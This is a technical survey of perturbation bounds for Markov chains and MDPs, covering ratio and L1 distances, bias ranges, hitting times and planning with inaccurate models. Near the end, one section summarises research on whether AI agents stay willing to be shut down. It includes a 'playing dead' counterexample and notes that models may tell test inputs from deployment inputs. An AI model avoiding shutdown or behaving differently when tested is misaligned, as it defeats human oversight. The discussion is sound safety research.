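The rarest transition is often unimportant, but dividing by η assumes that it is important. In *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) measured the importance of each transition separately, for chains whose states all form one closed class. They slightly increased the probability of moving from i to j, reduced the probability of staying in i by the same amount, and examined how quickly the long-run share of time in each state changed, relative to that share.

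The sensitivity depends on the probability H that a process starting in i visits j before it returns to i (staying in i for a step counts as a return). For the state whose share is most sensitive, the relative change per unit of added probability is between 1/(2H) and 1/H. The process can go directly to j, so H is at least p(j | i), and the sensitivity is at most 1/p(j | i). If the direct transition is the only route, H equals p(j | i), and dividing by p(j | i) is justified even when it is tiny. If there is a more likely route, H may be much larger and the sensitivity much smaller.

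For example, suppose the process moves from i to k with probability 1/2, directly to j with probability 10⁻⁹, and otherwise stays in i. From k it always moves to j, and from j always back to i. Because of the route through k, H is slightly above 1/2, so the sensitivity is at most 2. Raising the direct probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.001 makes it a million times larger, and a bound based on d_A/η becomes useless. But Thiede and colleagues' result limits the relative change in any state's long-run share to 0.2%. The largest actual change is about 0.15%, in the share of j.

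A bound can also use the speed at which the process settles in place of 1/η. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) uses a perturbation bound for models with the same support that requires the error to be small relative to a "generalised diameter". Suppose one state is picked from each closed class. The diameter is the largest expected time until the process first hits any of the picked states, over all choices of these states and all starting states. In the example with i, j and k, it is about 4 steps, whereas 1/η is a billion.

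However, a slow process isn't necessarily a sensitive one. Suppose a process starts by choosing one of two ladders with equal probability. Each ladder has 20 rungs, and at every rung the process either moves up or falls back to the start, with probability 1/2 each. Climbing past the top of the first ladder leads to G, and past the top of the second to B. Only about one attempt in a million succeeds, so the process takes about three million steps to reach G or B. If the probability of moving up changes to 0.501 on the first ladder and 0.499 on the second, the odds of reaching G become (0.501/0.499)^20, and the chance rises from 0.50 to 0.52. With 40 changed states and x = 0.002, the sharper bound on this change is 0.04. Multiplying the error of 0.001 by the three million steps would give a bound of about 3,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

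### Which bound to use

For discounted values, an analyst can use either the L1 bounds or the bounds based on η. The table compares them for two structurally equivalent models with ten states, where η = 0.1 in both models and d_A = 0.001. Each state-action pair has two possible next states, so the L1 error is 0.002. The values are normalised and the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Lobel and Parr | Chatterjee | Sharper bound from the odds |
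|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Limit at 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Lobel and Parr's bound is the best of the three up to a discount factor of about 0.98. Above that, the sharper of the two bounds based on η is better, and above about 0.996 Chatterjee's is better too. Only the bounds based on η apply to the long-run average. For small errors and two next states, Lobel and Parr's bound is about d_A/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1, and the sharper bound is about |S|d_A/(2η). The sharper bound is therefore smaller only when the horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about |S|/(2η), which is 50 steps here. With more next states, the L1 error can be larger for the same d_A, and the sharper bound may become better at a shorter horizon.

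Rare transitions shift the comparison in favour of the L1 bound. If η were 0.01 instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged, the sharper bound would rise to 0.46 and Chatterjee's to 5.7, which is too large to be useful. Lobel and Parr's would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on η.

A large number of states has a similar effect. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), which studies decisions made when some observations are missing, compares the true process with one that uses an estimated model of what goes missing. Its proof reduces the problem to two finite MDPs with the same support, whose transition probabilities differ by at most a given amount. The states of these MDPs are beliefs about the underlying situation, and the number of beliefs can grow very quickly with the number of steps. Because the rewards are discounted, an L1 bound is available that doesn't depend on the number of beliefs.

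An analyst can also combine the two kinds of bound, as Asadi and Chatterjee's proof does, when only a few transitions are extremely rare. Suppose that the models in the table also contain some transitions with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, no more than one for each state and action, and that nobody knows which of them exist. The ratio distance may then be infinite. But the analyst can delete these transitions from both models and give their probability to other next states that the two models share. At γ = 0.999, Lobel and Parr's bound implies that this changes each model's values by at most 0.0002. The modified models have the same support and η close to 0.1, so their values differ by at most about 0.05. The original values therefore also differ by at most about 0.05, whereas the L1 bound alone would allow 0.50. At γ = 0.999999, the deletions can change each model's values by up to 0.17,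 and the bound on the difference between the original values rises to about 0.38. As γ approaches 1, the deletions can change the values completely.

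## When is the long-run average stable even if the supports differ?

The bounds based on the ratio distance become infinite when one model contains a transition that the other lacks. Many such changes have little effect, and another bound covers them. If an MDP has the same optimal long-run average from every starting state, changing its transition probabilities moves that average by at most ε_T/2 times the range of its bias function, even if the supports differ. This range depends only on the original MDP and measures how much a good starting state is worth.

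### The bias function

Take a stationary policy whose long-run average g is the same from every state. Its bias function h satisfies

g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ p(u | s) h(u),

or g + h = r + Ph for short. The difference h(s) − h(u) is the extra total reward that the process collects by starting in s instead of u. Adding a constant to h leaves the equation true, so only such differences matter. The range of h, written sp(h), is its largest value minus its smallest.

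In the technology investment example, a country that always invests the most eventually reaches the high level and earns 8 billion dollars a year from then on, so g is 8 from every level. We can set h to 0 at the high level. At the medium level, 8 + h = 4 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4h, which gives h = −6.67, and the same calculation gives −20 at the low level. A country that starts at the low level earns 20 billion dollars less in total than one that starts at the high level, so the range of h is 20.

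Now let P′ be the changed transition matrix, and let μ′ be the long-run share of time that the changed process spends in each state, from some given start. These shares satisfy μ′ = μ′P′, and the new average is g′ = μ′r. Multiplying the bias equation by μ′ gives g + μ′h = g′ + μ′Ph. Replacing μ′h with μ′P′h and rearranging gives

g′ − g = μ′(P′ − P)h.

This identity is exact for errors of any size. It weights the local error (P′ − P)h in each state by the fraction of time the changed process spends there. The derivation requires no assumption about supports, and the changed process may have several closed classes, in which case g′ and μ′ depend on the starting state.

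Suppose the largest investment preserves the high level with probability 0.99 instead of 1, and the missing 0.01 goes to the medium level. The country then spends 60/61 of its years at the high level, and the average falls by 60/61 × 0.01 × 6.67, or 0.066. If the missing 0.01 goes to the low level, the average falls by 60/62 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.194. In both cases the high level is no longer a closed class, but the average doesn't jump, because a country that leaves the high level returns to it within a few years.

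At most ε_T/2 of the probability in any row is misplaced, and moving one unit of probability changes the average of h by at most sp(h). Therefore

|g′ − g| ≤ (ε_T/2) × sp(h).

In the example this bound is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, slightly more than the drop of 0.194. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this inequality and counts errors only at states and actions that the policy can reach, since μ′ is zero everywhere else.

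The range of h has the same role here as the horizon 1/(1 − γ) has in the simulation lemma, but it doesn't depend on γ.

### From one policy to the best policy

For optimal averages, the bias function comes from the optimality equation

g* + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(u | s, a) h(u)],

which has a solution with a single number g* when the optimal average is the same from every state. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, proves that the bound carries over. The proof treats the two directions separately.

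The optimal average cannot fall by more than the bound for a single policy. The decision-maker can keep following a policy that attains the maximum in the original equation, and that policy has average g* from every state in the original MDP.

To see that the optimal average cannot rise by more, take any stationary policy in the changed MDP. The original equation contains a maximum, so the policy's actions satisfy r + Ph ≤ g* + h. Multiplying by the policy's long-run shares μ′ in the changed MDP gives

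g′ ≤ g* + μ′(P′ − P)h ≤ g* + (ε_T/2) × sp(h).

This bound holds for every policy, including one that exploits a transition missing from the original process. If the rewards also differ, the bound grows by ε_R.

The condition concerns only the optimal average. Other policies may have averages that depend on the starting state. In the country example, choosing the middle investment at the medium level keeps the country there forever at 5 a year. The optimality equation can have several solutions with different ranges. The proof works for any of them, so an analyst can use the one with the smallest range.

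Boone's inequality uses the bias range of only one of the two models. If both models satisfy the condition, the analyst can choose the smaller range, and the choice can matter. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the worst average over a set of models near a nominal one, and constructs cases in which the bias ranges of the nominal and worst-case problems are prescribed separately. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) needs the optimal average to vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so that a worst model exists in a closed and bounded set. Its proof first bounds the bias ranges of all nearby models through travel times, and its estimate adds the ranges of both models. Boone's inequality gives continuity without first bounding the ranges of nearby models.

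The bias function h is less stable than the average. Suppose state x has reward 0.5 and the process never leaves it, while two other states, y and z, alternate with rewards 1 and 0. The average is 0.5 everywhere. If we normalize h in the usual way, so that it averages to zero within each closed class, h is 0 at x, 0.25 at y and −0.25 at z. Adding a transition from x to y with any positive probability raises h(x) to 0.25 but leaves every average at 0.5. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* therefore requires a shared support for its general bound on changes in the bias.

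### Travel times

The range of h is small when the decision-maker can get quickly from bad states to good ones. Boone gives a proof of this known result, using the diameter D of the MDP. To find D, take for each pair of states the expected travel time under the fastest policy, and then take the largest of these times over all pairs. The result is

sp(h) ≤ D × (largest reward − smallest reward).

A decision-maker who starts in a bad state can first travel to a good one and then behave optimally. Each step of the trip loses at most the difference between g* and the smallest reward, so the bad start is worse by at most the expected length of the trip times the range of rewards. The country needs 3.33 years on average to move from the low level to the high one, and the fastest trip between any other two levels takes no longer on average. Its rewards lie between 0 and 9.5, so a bad start can be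 worse by at most 31.7. The actual difference is 20.

Sometimes the range of h is easy to find. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (2025) starts from MDPs in which the reward is the sum of a state term and an action term, and the next state depends only on the action. It shows that a perturbation of size ε changes the optimal average by an amount of order ε, but doesn't specify the constant. The bias equation gives a constant for perturbations of the transitions. Every state has the same possible futures, so h equals the state term plus a constant, and sp(h) is the range of the state term.

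The result does not cover the three-state example, in which the process leaves s for an absorbing good state G or an absorbing bad state B, because the long-run average differs between states. The bias equation would require g to be 1 at G and 0 at B. The theorem does apply if the process returns to s from G and from B with a small probability δ. All states then have the same average, but h(G) − h(B) is 1/δ. The table shows the effect when the probability of moving from s to G rises from 0.01 to 0.012 and the probability of moving from s to B falls from 0.01 to 0.008.

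| Return probability δ | Range of h | Bound | Actual change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.100 |

The bound becomes useless as δ shrinks, although the change approaches 0.1. The bound allows for a process that spends all its time in s, where the error is, but the actual fraction of time spent there is δ/(δ + 0.02). In the exact identity, this small fraction cancels the large range. The two models have the same support, so the odds bound also applies, and it limits the change to 0.101 in every row.

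When the supports differ, a large bias range can reflect a real jump in the long-run average. In Solan's example, the perturbed model moves from s (reward 0) to t (reward 1) with probability 1/n and never returns. Its average is 1 from both states, so we can treat it as the original model and remove the transition from s to t. The bias range is n and the L1 error is 2/n, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the average at s changes.

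The average can also change almost completely when every state can reach every other state in both models. Ortner's *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a three-state example of the harm merging similar states can do. From state 1, the process moves to state 3 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to state 2. From states 2 and 3, it returns to state 1 with probability 0.01/n and otherwise stays. The reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, and for large n the average is about 0.01. States 1 and 2 have similar transition probabilities, so an analyst may merge them and average their rows. That adds a transition from state 2 to state 3 with probability 0.005. The L1 error is only 0.01, but for n = 1,000 the average rises from 0.01 to 0.998. Leaving state 3 takes 100,000 steps on average, and the range of h is also 100,000.

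Ortner bounds the loss from merging using a mixing time, the expected time to reach a state drawn at random according to the long-run shares. His bound for optimal averages uses the largest mixing time of any policy. Boone's bound uses only the bias range of the optimal equation, so a slow-mixing policy that nobody would choose does not weaken it.

### The fundamental matrix and hitting times

For Markov chains whose states all form one closed class, these results have a long history. The long-run shares μ, known as the stationary distribution, are then the same from every start. In 1968 Schweitzer proved that

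μ′ − μ = μ′(P′ − P)Z, where Z = (I − P + Π)⁻¹.

Every row of Π equals μ, and Z is the fundamental matrix of the chain. Hunter's *Stationary Distributions and Mean First Passage Times of Perturbed Markov Chains* derives this formula and several related ones from one general equation. Together, μ = μP and μ′ = μ′P′ give (μ′ − μ)(I − P) = μ′(P′ − P). Both sets of shares sum to 1, so (μ′ − μ)Π is zero, and we can add Π to I − P without changing the left-hand side. The new matrix has an inverse, which gives the formula.

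For any reward r, the vector Zr solves the bias equation, so column j of Z is the bias function when the reward is 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere. The long-run average of that reward is μ_j. Schweitzer's formula combines the bias identities for all these rewards, one for each state j.

Let m_ij be the hitting time from i to j, meaning the expected number of steps until a process that starts in i first visits j. In column j of Z, the entry for j exceeds the entry for i by μ_j m_ij. The range of the column is thus μ_j times the longest hitting time to j, and the bias bound becomes

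|μ′_j − μ_j| / μ_j ≤ (ε_T/2) × max over i of m_ij.

Cho and Meyer published this bound in 2000. Hunter's proposed sharpening, which subtracts the shortest hitting time from the longest, cannot be right. In a two-state chain, each state can be reached from only one other state, so the longest and shortest hitting times are equal. The sharper bound would then be zero, which would mean that no perturbation could change the long-run shares. Hunter's proof omits the case where the chain starts in j itself and the hitting time to j is zero.

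A condition number multiplies the error in the data to give a limit on the error in the result. Ipsen and Meyer (1994), in *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains*, had already used the longest hitting time to j as the condition number for the relative error in μ_j, though they wrote it as the norm of an inverse matrix. They proved that if one state has a small condition number, all long-run shares are stable in absolute terms. The bias function shows why. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the process reaches some state c within T steps on average from anywhere, it can gain at most (1 − g)T or lose at most gT relative to the average before reaching c, so sp(h) is at most T. A single state with a small T therefore makes the average stable for every such reward.

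Relative errors can still be large. In one of Ipsen and Meyer's examples, a parameter of a three-state chain rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The share of time spent in the rarest state becomes about ten thousand times larger, but increases by no more than 0.0001. For an average reward, only the absolute change matters, unless the rewards in the rare state are enormous.

### Errors in single transitions

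A condition number combines the largest error with the worst sensitivity, even if they occur in different places. When only one row changes, Hunter has an exact formula. Suppose that in state r an amount ε of probability moves from next state a to next state b. Then the relative change in the share of any state j is

(μ′_j − μ_j) / μ_j = ε μ′_r (m_aj − m_bj),

where m_jj counts as 0. The share of b always rises and the share of a always falls. No other state's share changes by a larger proportion than both of these, because a trip from a to j takes no longer on average than a trip from a to b followed by one from b to j. The effect therefore depends on how far apart a and b are, and on how often the process visits r.

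This formula accounts for the 0.15% change in the earlier chain where the process usually travels from i through k to j. The hitting time from i to j is 3 steps, and the changed process spends half its time in i. Moving 0.001 of probability from staying in i to the direct transition to j therefore raises the share of time spent in j by a proportion of 0.001 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.0015.

Thiede and colleagues cover errors in many rows. They begin with the transition probabilities that both chains are certain to have. For instance, if an entry is 0.3 with a possible error of 0.1, at least 0.2 is certain. Let Q_ij be the probability H of visiting j from i before returning to i, for a process that uses only this certain part and stops whenever it would need the rest. Then the logarithm of every long-run share changes by at most

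Σ |p′(j | i) − p(j | i)| / Q_ij,

with the sum running over all pairs of different states. An entry may be zero in one chain and positive in the other, as long as Q_ij stays positive through other routes. In the chain with the detour through k, the earlier limit of 0.2% therefore still holds if the direct transition is absent from one model. The same calculation tells an analyst which tiny entries of a large matrix can safely be set to zero.

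The advantage can be large. Thiede and colleagues tested a simplified problem from statistical physics, in which the condition numbers in eight published bounds grow exponentially as the temperature falls. But many of the researchers' own sensitivities for individual transitions stay bounded, because the process can easily move between the states involved by other routes.

### Accuracy only for frequent transitions

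Solan and Vieille compare transition probabilities by their ratios, as the ratio distance does, but require accuracy only for transitions that occur often. They judge "often" against how frequently the chain leaves its most isolated set of states. If a set C contains some but not all of the states, the chain leaves C with a long-run frequency equal to the sum, over s in C, of μ_s times the probability of leaving C from s. The smallest such frequency over all choices of C is ζ, a variant of conductance.

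A second chain with transition probabilities p′ is (ε, β)-close to the first if p′(t | s)/p(t | s) is within β of 1 whenever μ_s p(t | s) or μ_s p′(t | s) is at least εζ. If both products are smaller than εζ, the ratio is unrestricted, and the transition can be possible in only one of the chains. Both products use the first chain's shares μ, so the relation is not symmetric.

The theorem says that if β is small and ε is below β(1 − β)/(L|S|⁴), then the second chain's states also form one closed class, and every long-run share changes by a proportion of at most 18βL. Here

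L = Σ C(|S|, n) × n^|S|, summed over n from 1 to |S| − 1,

where C(|S|, n) is the number of sets of n states. The proof uses the cycle-free graphs from the shared-support bound, and L is an upper limit on how many there are. Graphs that weigh less than β times the heaviest one matter little, because together they cause a relative error of at most βL. In the remaining graphs, every arrow turns out to be a frequent transition, so its probability is accurate to within β.

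The definition correctly identifies the rare transitions in which errors matter. In Solan and Vieille's example with states a, b and c, falling into c is rare, but it is the only way out of {a, b}, so its frequency is well above εζ and its ratio has to be accurate. In the chain with the detour through k, the process leaves every set of states at least once in four steps on average even without the direct transition from i to j, so a small enough error in that transition's probability does no harm.

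The constants are very large, however. For three states,

L = 3 × 1³ + 3 × 2³ = 27,

although there are only 15 cycle-free graphs, and 18L is 486. To guarantee that no share changes by more than 10%, β must be at most about 0.0002 and ε below about 10⁻⁷. In the chain with the detour, ζ is 1/4, so the theorem lets the direct transition vary freely only while its probability stays below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound of Thiede and colleagues is still informative at 0.001. For ten states, L is about 130 billion. An analyst who needs a number would do better with hitting times or the entrywise bound.

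## How much is lost by following a plan made for a slightly wrong model?

A decision-maker who follows a plan made for a slightly wrong model loses at most twice the largest error in the model's values for fixed policies. Let π be an optimal policy in the true process and π′ an optimal policy in the model. Write V for true values and V′ for the model's values, and suppose that no policy's value differs by more than B between the two. The loss from following π′ is

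V_π − V_π′ = (V_π − V′_π) + (V′_π − V′_π′) + (V′_π′ − V_π′).

The first and last terms compare the same policy in the true process and in the model, so each is at most B. The middle term is at most 0, because π′ is optimal in the model. The loss is therefore at most 2B. Lobel and Parr apply this argument to their bound for discounted values, but it also works for long-run averages.

The loss can be positive only if the model's value for π is too low or its value for π′ is too high. In the earlier example of gambling on G or waiting for 0.55 per step, the model's value for the gamble was too high by 0.167 and its value for waiting was exact. The loss could therefore be at most 0.167, and it was 0.05.

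The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose a process starts in a state with two actions, the first earning 0.099 per step and the second earning nothing. Under either action, the process leaves the state with probability 0.001 at each step. The first action actually leads to the good state G and the second to the bad state B, but the model swaps these destinations. At γ = 0.99, both actions have a normalised value of 0.090 in the model, so a planner may choose the second. Its true value is 0, while the first action's is 0.180, so the planner loses 0.180. The L1 error is 0.002, which gives a bound of 0.090 on the error in a fixed policy's value under Lobel and Parr's result. The loss is exactly twice this bound.

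### Similar values, different policies

A plan can lose very little and still differ greatly from the best policy. Suppose a model gives a delivery a 0.90001 probability of success by road and 0.9 by sea. If the road estimate is correct but the true probability by sea is 0.90002, the delivery should go by sea, through entirely different states. Sending it by road lowers the probability of success by only 0.00001.

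Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a similar contrast for changes in rewards. The optimal value of each action changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any reward, but the set of optimal actions is only upper hemicontinuous. With finitely many actions, a small enough change can therefore remove actions from the set but not add new ones. If two actions tie for optimal, an arbitrarily small change can remove either one, so any rule for choosing a single optimal action must jump for some such changes. Xu is concerned with language models trained by reinforcement learning, where many answers can earn the same reward but users care which one they get. Rewarding randomness in the policy makes the policy vary smoothly with the rewards, but also makes it somewhat suboptimal.

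Given the bound B, a policy can match or exceed the true value of π′ only if its value in the model is within 2B of the model's optimum.

### An error threshold for structurally equivalent models

For long-run goals, Chatterjee turns the factor-two argument into a condition on the transition probabilities. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimum in every state. Suppose two MDPs are structurally equivalent, η is the smallest positive transition probability in one of them, and

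d_A ≤ (η/2) × ((1 + ε/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1).

Then every deterministic stationary policy that is optimal in one MDP is ε-optimal in the other.

The proof uses q = (1 + ε/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1. Chatterjee's bound limits the error in each fixed policy's value to (1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1. Twice this is at most ε if d_R ≤ q, so the remaining step is to find a bound on d_A that guarantees d_R ≤ q. Chatterjee uses the inequality d_R ≤ d_A/η, which is false if η comes from only one of the models. If it were true, d_A ≤ ηq would be enough, and the factor 1/2 in the threshold would be unnecessary.

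The theorem still holds because of that spare factor. The corrected inequality, d_R ≤ d_A/(η − d_A), requires d_A to be at most ηq/(1 + q). Chatterjee's threshold, ηq/2, is no larger than this as long as q is at most 1. This holds for every ε up to 1, and larger ε are irrelevant because the MDP's values lie between 0 and 1.

For ten states, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, q is about 0.00244 and the threshold is about 0.00006. Probabilities rounded to four decimal places are accurate enough, but three places may not be. Estimating a probability near 1/2 with a standard error of 0.00006 takes about 70 million observations, which few applications can provide for every state and action. The threshold is only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still produce a very good plan.

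Much of the strictness comes from the proof. Suppose the odds V/(1 − V) of any fixed policy change by a factor of at most R between the two models. The true odds of π are then at most R times its odds in the model, which are no higher than those of π′, which are in turn at most R times the true odds of π′. The true odds of the two policies therefore differ by a factor of at most R², and the loss is at most

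(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = ((1 + x)/(1 − x))^|S| and x = d_A/η.

In the example, this allows d_A to be 0.0005, about eight times Chatterjee's threshold. Three decimal places are then enough, and the number of observations needed falls from 70 million to about a million.

No such threshold exists if the supports can differ. In the earlier choice between waiting and trying a rare exit to G, someone whose model leaves out the exit will wait and lose 0.45 in long-run value, however small the exit's probability is.

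### Planning with a shorter horizon

When a model is inaccurate, planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the goal can give a better result. Suppose one action earns 0.05 per step and stays in the same state. A second action earns nothing and also stays there, except that in the model it moves to G with probability 0.001 per step. At γ = 0.99, the second action is worth 0.090 in the model, so the planner chooses it. If the transition to G does not actually exist, this choice loses 0.05 relative to the first action. At γ = 0.9, the second action is worth only 0.009 in the model, so the planner chooses the first, which is correct if the transition does not exist. If the transition is real, planning with 0.9 loses 0.04 at the true discount factor of 0.99.

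Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a bound with one term for each of these risks. The true discount factor is γ_e, and the planner uses γ, which is no larger. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the planner has n observations of the next state for each state and action. With probability at least 1 − α, the loss in unnormalised value is at most

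(1/(1 − γ_e) − 1/(1 − γ)) + 2c/(1 − γ)²,

where c = √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/α)/(2n)), |A| is the number of actions and |Π| is a number of policies explained below. The first term limits the loss from giving too little weight to later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_e. The second limits the loss from errors in the model. Its factor of 2 comes from the factor-two argument, and it grows with γ.

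The set Π contains the deterministic stationary policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ. If γ = 0 and there are no ties, it contains one policy, because only immediate rewards matter. Jiang and colleagues show that raising γ never removes a policy from the set. Suppose a policy is optimal for some process at γ = 0.9. We can slow that process down so that at each step it stays in its current state with probability about 0.91 and otherwise moves as before. Policies then rank in the same order at γ = 0.99 as they did in the original process at 0.9. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| policies, unless the highest reward is the same in every state. Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting, where a larger class of candidate models makes it easier to fit noise.

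The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a discount factor. Let H be the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ). If we replace |Π| with the total number of policies, c no longer depends on γ, and the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4c), provided this lies between 1 and the true horizon. With ten states, two actions, γ_e = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the bound is smallest at the true horizon of 100 steps only after about 1.1 million observations of each state-action pair. With 25 observations of each pair, it is smallest at γ = 0, where its value is about 100, the largest possible loss.

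Experiments by Jiang and colleagues give better guidance. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five next states. For each MDP, they simulated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps with random actions. Even the largest data sets had only about 25 observations per state and action. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the plans in the true MDP with a discount factor of 0.99. As the planning discount factor rose, the loss fell and then rose. The best planning discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and was higher for larger data sets.

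A planner cannot find the best discount factor this way because it does not know the true MDP. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried cross-validation, which makes plans from one part of the data and evaluates them in a model estimated from the rest. At each sample size, the resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor they compared it with. They found a similar pattern when the model was accurate but too large to solve exactly. A planner that sampled simulated runs did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best number of steps increased with the number of runs.

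### Errors that following the plan does not reveal

Someone who follows π′ can observe what it earns and so eventually discover that the model's value for it is too high. But if the model's value for a better policy is too low, they may never find out, because they collect no data on actions that π′ does not take.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for an operator whose simulator accurately describes the past, but whose system may have changed since. If the system has not changed, the simulator's optimal policy maximizes expected total reward. If it has, that policy can earn far less than other strategies, even if the operator keeps updating the simulator.

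In their example, an operator has two actions, and the payoff of the first never changes. Suppose the second initially pays 1 less, but its payoff rises by 0.01 each period the operator takes the first. The two payoffs are equal after 100 periods. Over 300 periods, the best plan switches to the second action after 200 and earns 1 more per period for the remaining 100, a gain of 100. An operator who relies on the simulator never switches, because the observed payoffs match its predictions exactly. The loss grows with the square of the time remaining after the two payoffs become equal, since a longer horizon allows both a larger advantage and more periods to use it.

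To detect such a change, the operator has to try the other action, which causes a loss if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues derive a minimum for this loss. Until the first trial, the operator's records give no evidence of whether the change has happened. A method that detects the change with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 must therefore try the other action at least once with probability 0.85 or more, even in an unchanged system. Its expected loss in that system is at least 0.85 times the minimum loss from a trial. The actual loss may be higher, because noisy outcomes may require many more trials.

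Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. They compared the simulator's original policy with updating the simulator from ordinary sales, exploring on all machines, and running randomised tests on some machines with a limit on their simulated cost. When stocking mistakes were cheap and demand changed at few machines, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than 1%. When mistakes were expensive and demand rose at many machines beyond what the original policy stocked, the median gain across different speeds of change was 72% for the tests and 51% for updating alone. Two exploration methods gained 50% and 35%.

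The results were very different when mistakes caused large losses but demand had not changed. The tests usually reduced earnings by about 2% of the original policy's value compared with updating alone, while one exploration method earned 16–30% less than the original policy and the other earned 87–96% less. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating how much testing would lose, but using it to choose among the possible tests was no better than choosing at random.

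### Behaviour that the value does not measure

The factor-two argument bounds only the loss in the quantity that the planner maximises. Other consequences of a policy can change completely when the best action changes. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study one of these, whether an AI agent allows itself to be shut down, in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They represent the agent as a policy in an MDP and shutdown as a set of states that the process cannot leave.

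They first consider agents whose policies are close to optimal for a known reward. To compare MDPs that may have different states, they use a bisimulation metric like that of Tao and colleagues. The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the nearest state in the other. They call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average from any starting state.

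Gunter and colleagues prove that for every (N, ε)-safe MDP there is a δ > 0 such that every MDP within distance δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its shutdown states are more than √δ away from all its other states. In the new MDP, the guarantee covers only policies within ε/2 of optimal, instead of ε, which allows for small differences in value between the two MDPs. The theorem gives no formula for δ, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small.

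The condition on the shutdown states is necessary. In a counterexample called "playing dead", every transition to shutdown leads instead to a new state that closely resembles shutdown. In this state, the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward and has a tiny probability of returning it to normal operation. The new MDP can be arbitrarily close to the original, but an agent that used to shut down no longer does.

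This counterexample is somewhat artificial, because the perturbation removes every route to real shutdown. But the problem remains if the agent can choose between real shutdown, which earns nothing, and the similar state, which is worth slightly more. An optimal policy chooses the similar state, so the agent keeps operating, even though the difference in value is tiny, as in the delivery example.

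Gunter and colleagues also consider agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model whose output depends smoothly on a numerical representation of its input. They prove that a small total change in the transition probabilities and the positions of these representations can suddenly raise the probability of eventual shutdown but cannot suddenly lower it. The sudden rise has the same cause as the jumps in long-run values. If every action gains a one-in-a-million chance of leading to shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, after at most a million steps on average. They point out that this would not make a dangerous agent safe, because the agent could do harm or resist shutdown for a long time first.

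For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than

|S_safe| × (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

times the size of the change. Here |S_safe| is the number of shutdown states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to the other states from which shutdown is possible. It is close to 1 if the process can stay among those states for a long time. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, so the bound is already uninformative for a total change of 0.0001.

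If only the transition probabilities change, counting visits gives a much tighter bound. The process visits each of these states at most 1/(1 − λ) times on average. At each visit, the error can lower the chance of shutdown by at most the misplaced probability, which is half the L1 error in that state's transitions. For small changes, the multiplier is therefore about 1/(2(1 − λ)), or 50 in the example.

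Either bound is useful only if deployment inputs resemble test inputs. Gunter and colleagues note that a more capable language model may distinguish the two more easily, which would move their representations further apart and weaken the guarantee.

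## What can be guaranteed when the model is learned from data?

With enough data, a learner can guarantee nearly correct discounted values without any prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. For long-run values, no fixed number of observations is enough for every process, so a guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities.

### From observations to distances

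Suppose a learner observes n independent next states for one state and action, and estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency. Let δ be the chance of failure that the learner accepts. Half the L1 error is the largest amount by which the frequency of any set of next states exceeds its probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, this excess is ε_T/2 or more for a given set with probability at most exp(−nε_T²/2). If k next states are possible, 2^k − 2 sets matter (all except the empty set and the full one). The L1 error is therefore below ε_T with probability at least 1 − δ if

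n ≥ 2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ)/ε_T².

For ε_T = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 18,000 observations for two possible next states, 50,000 for ten and 360,000 for a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many observations.

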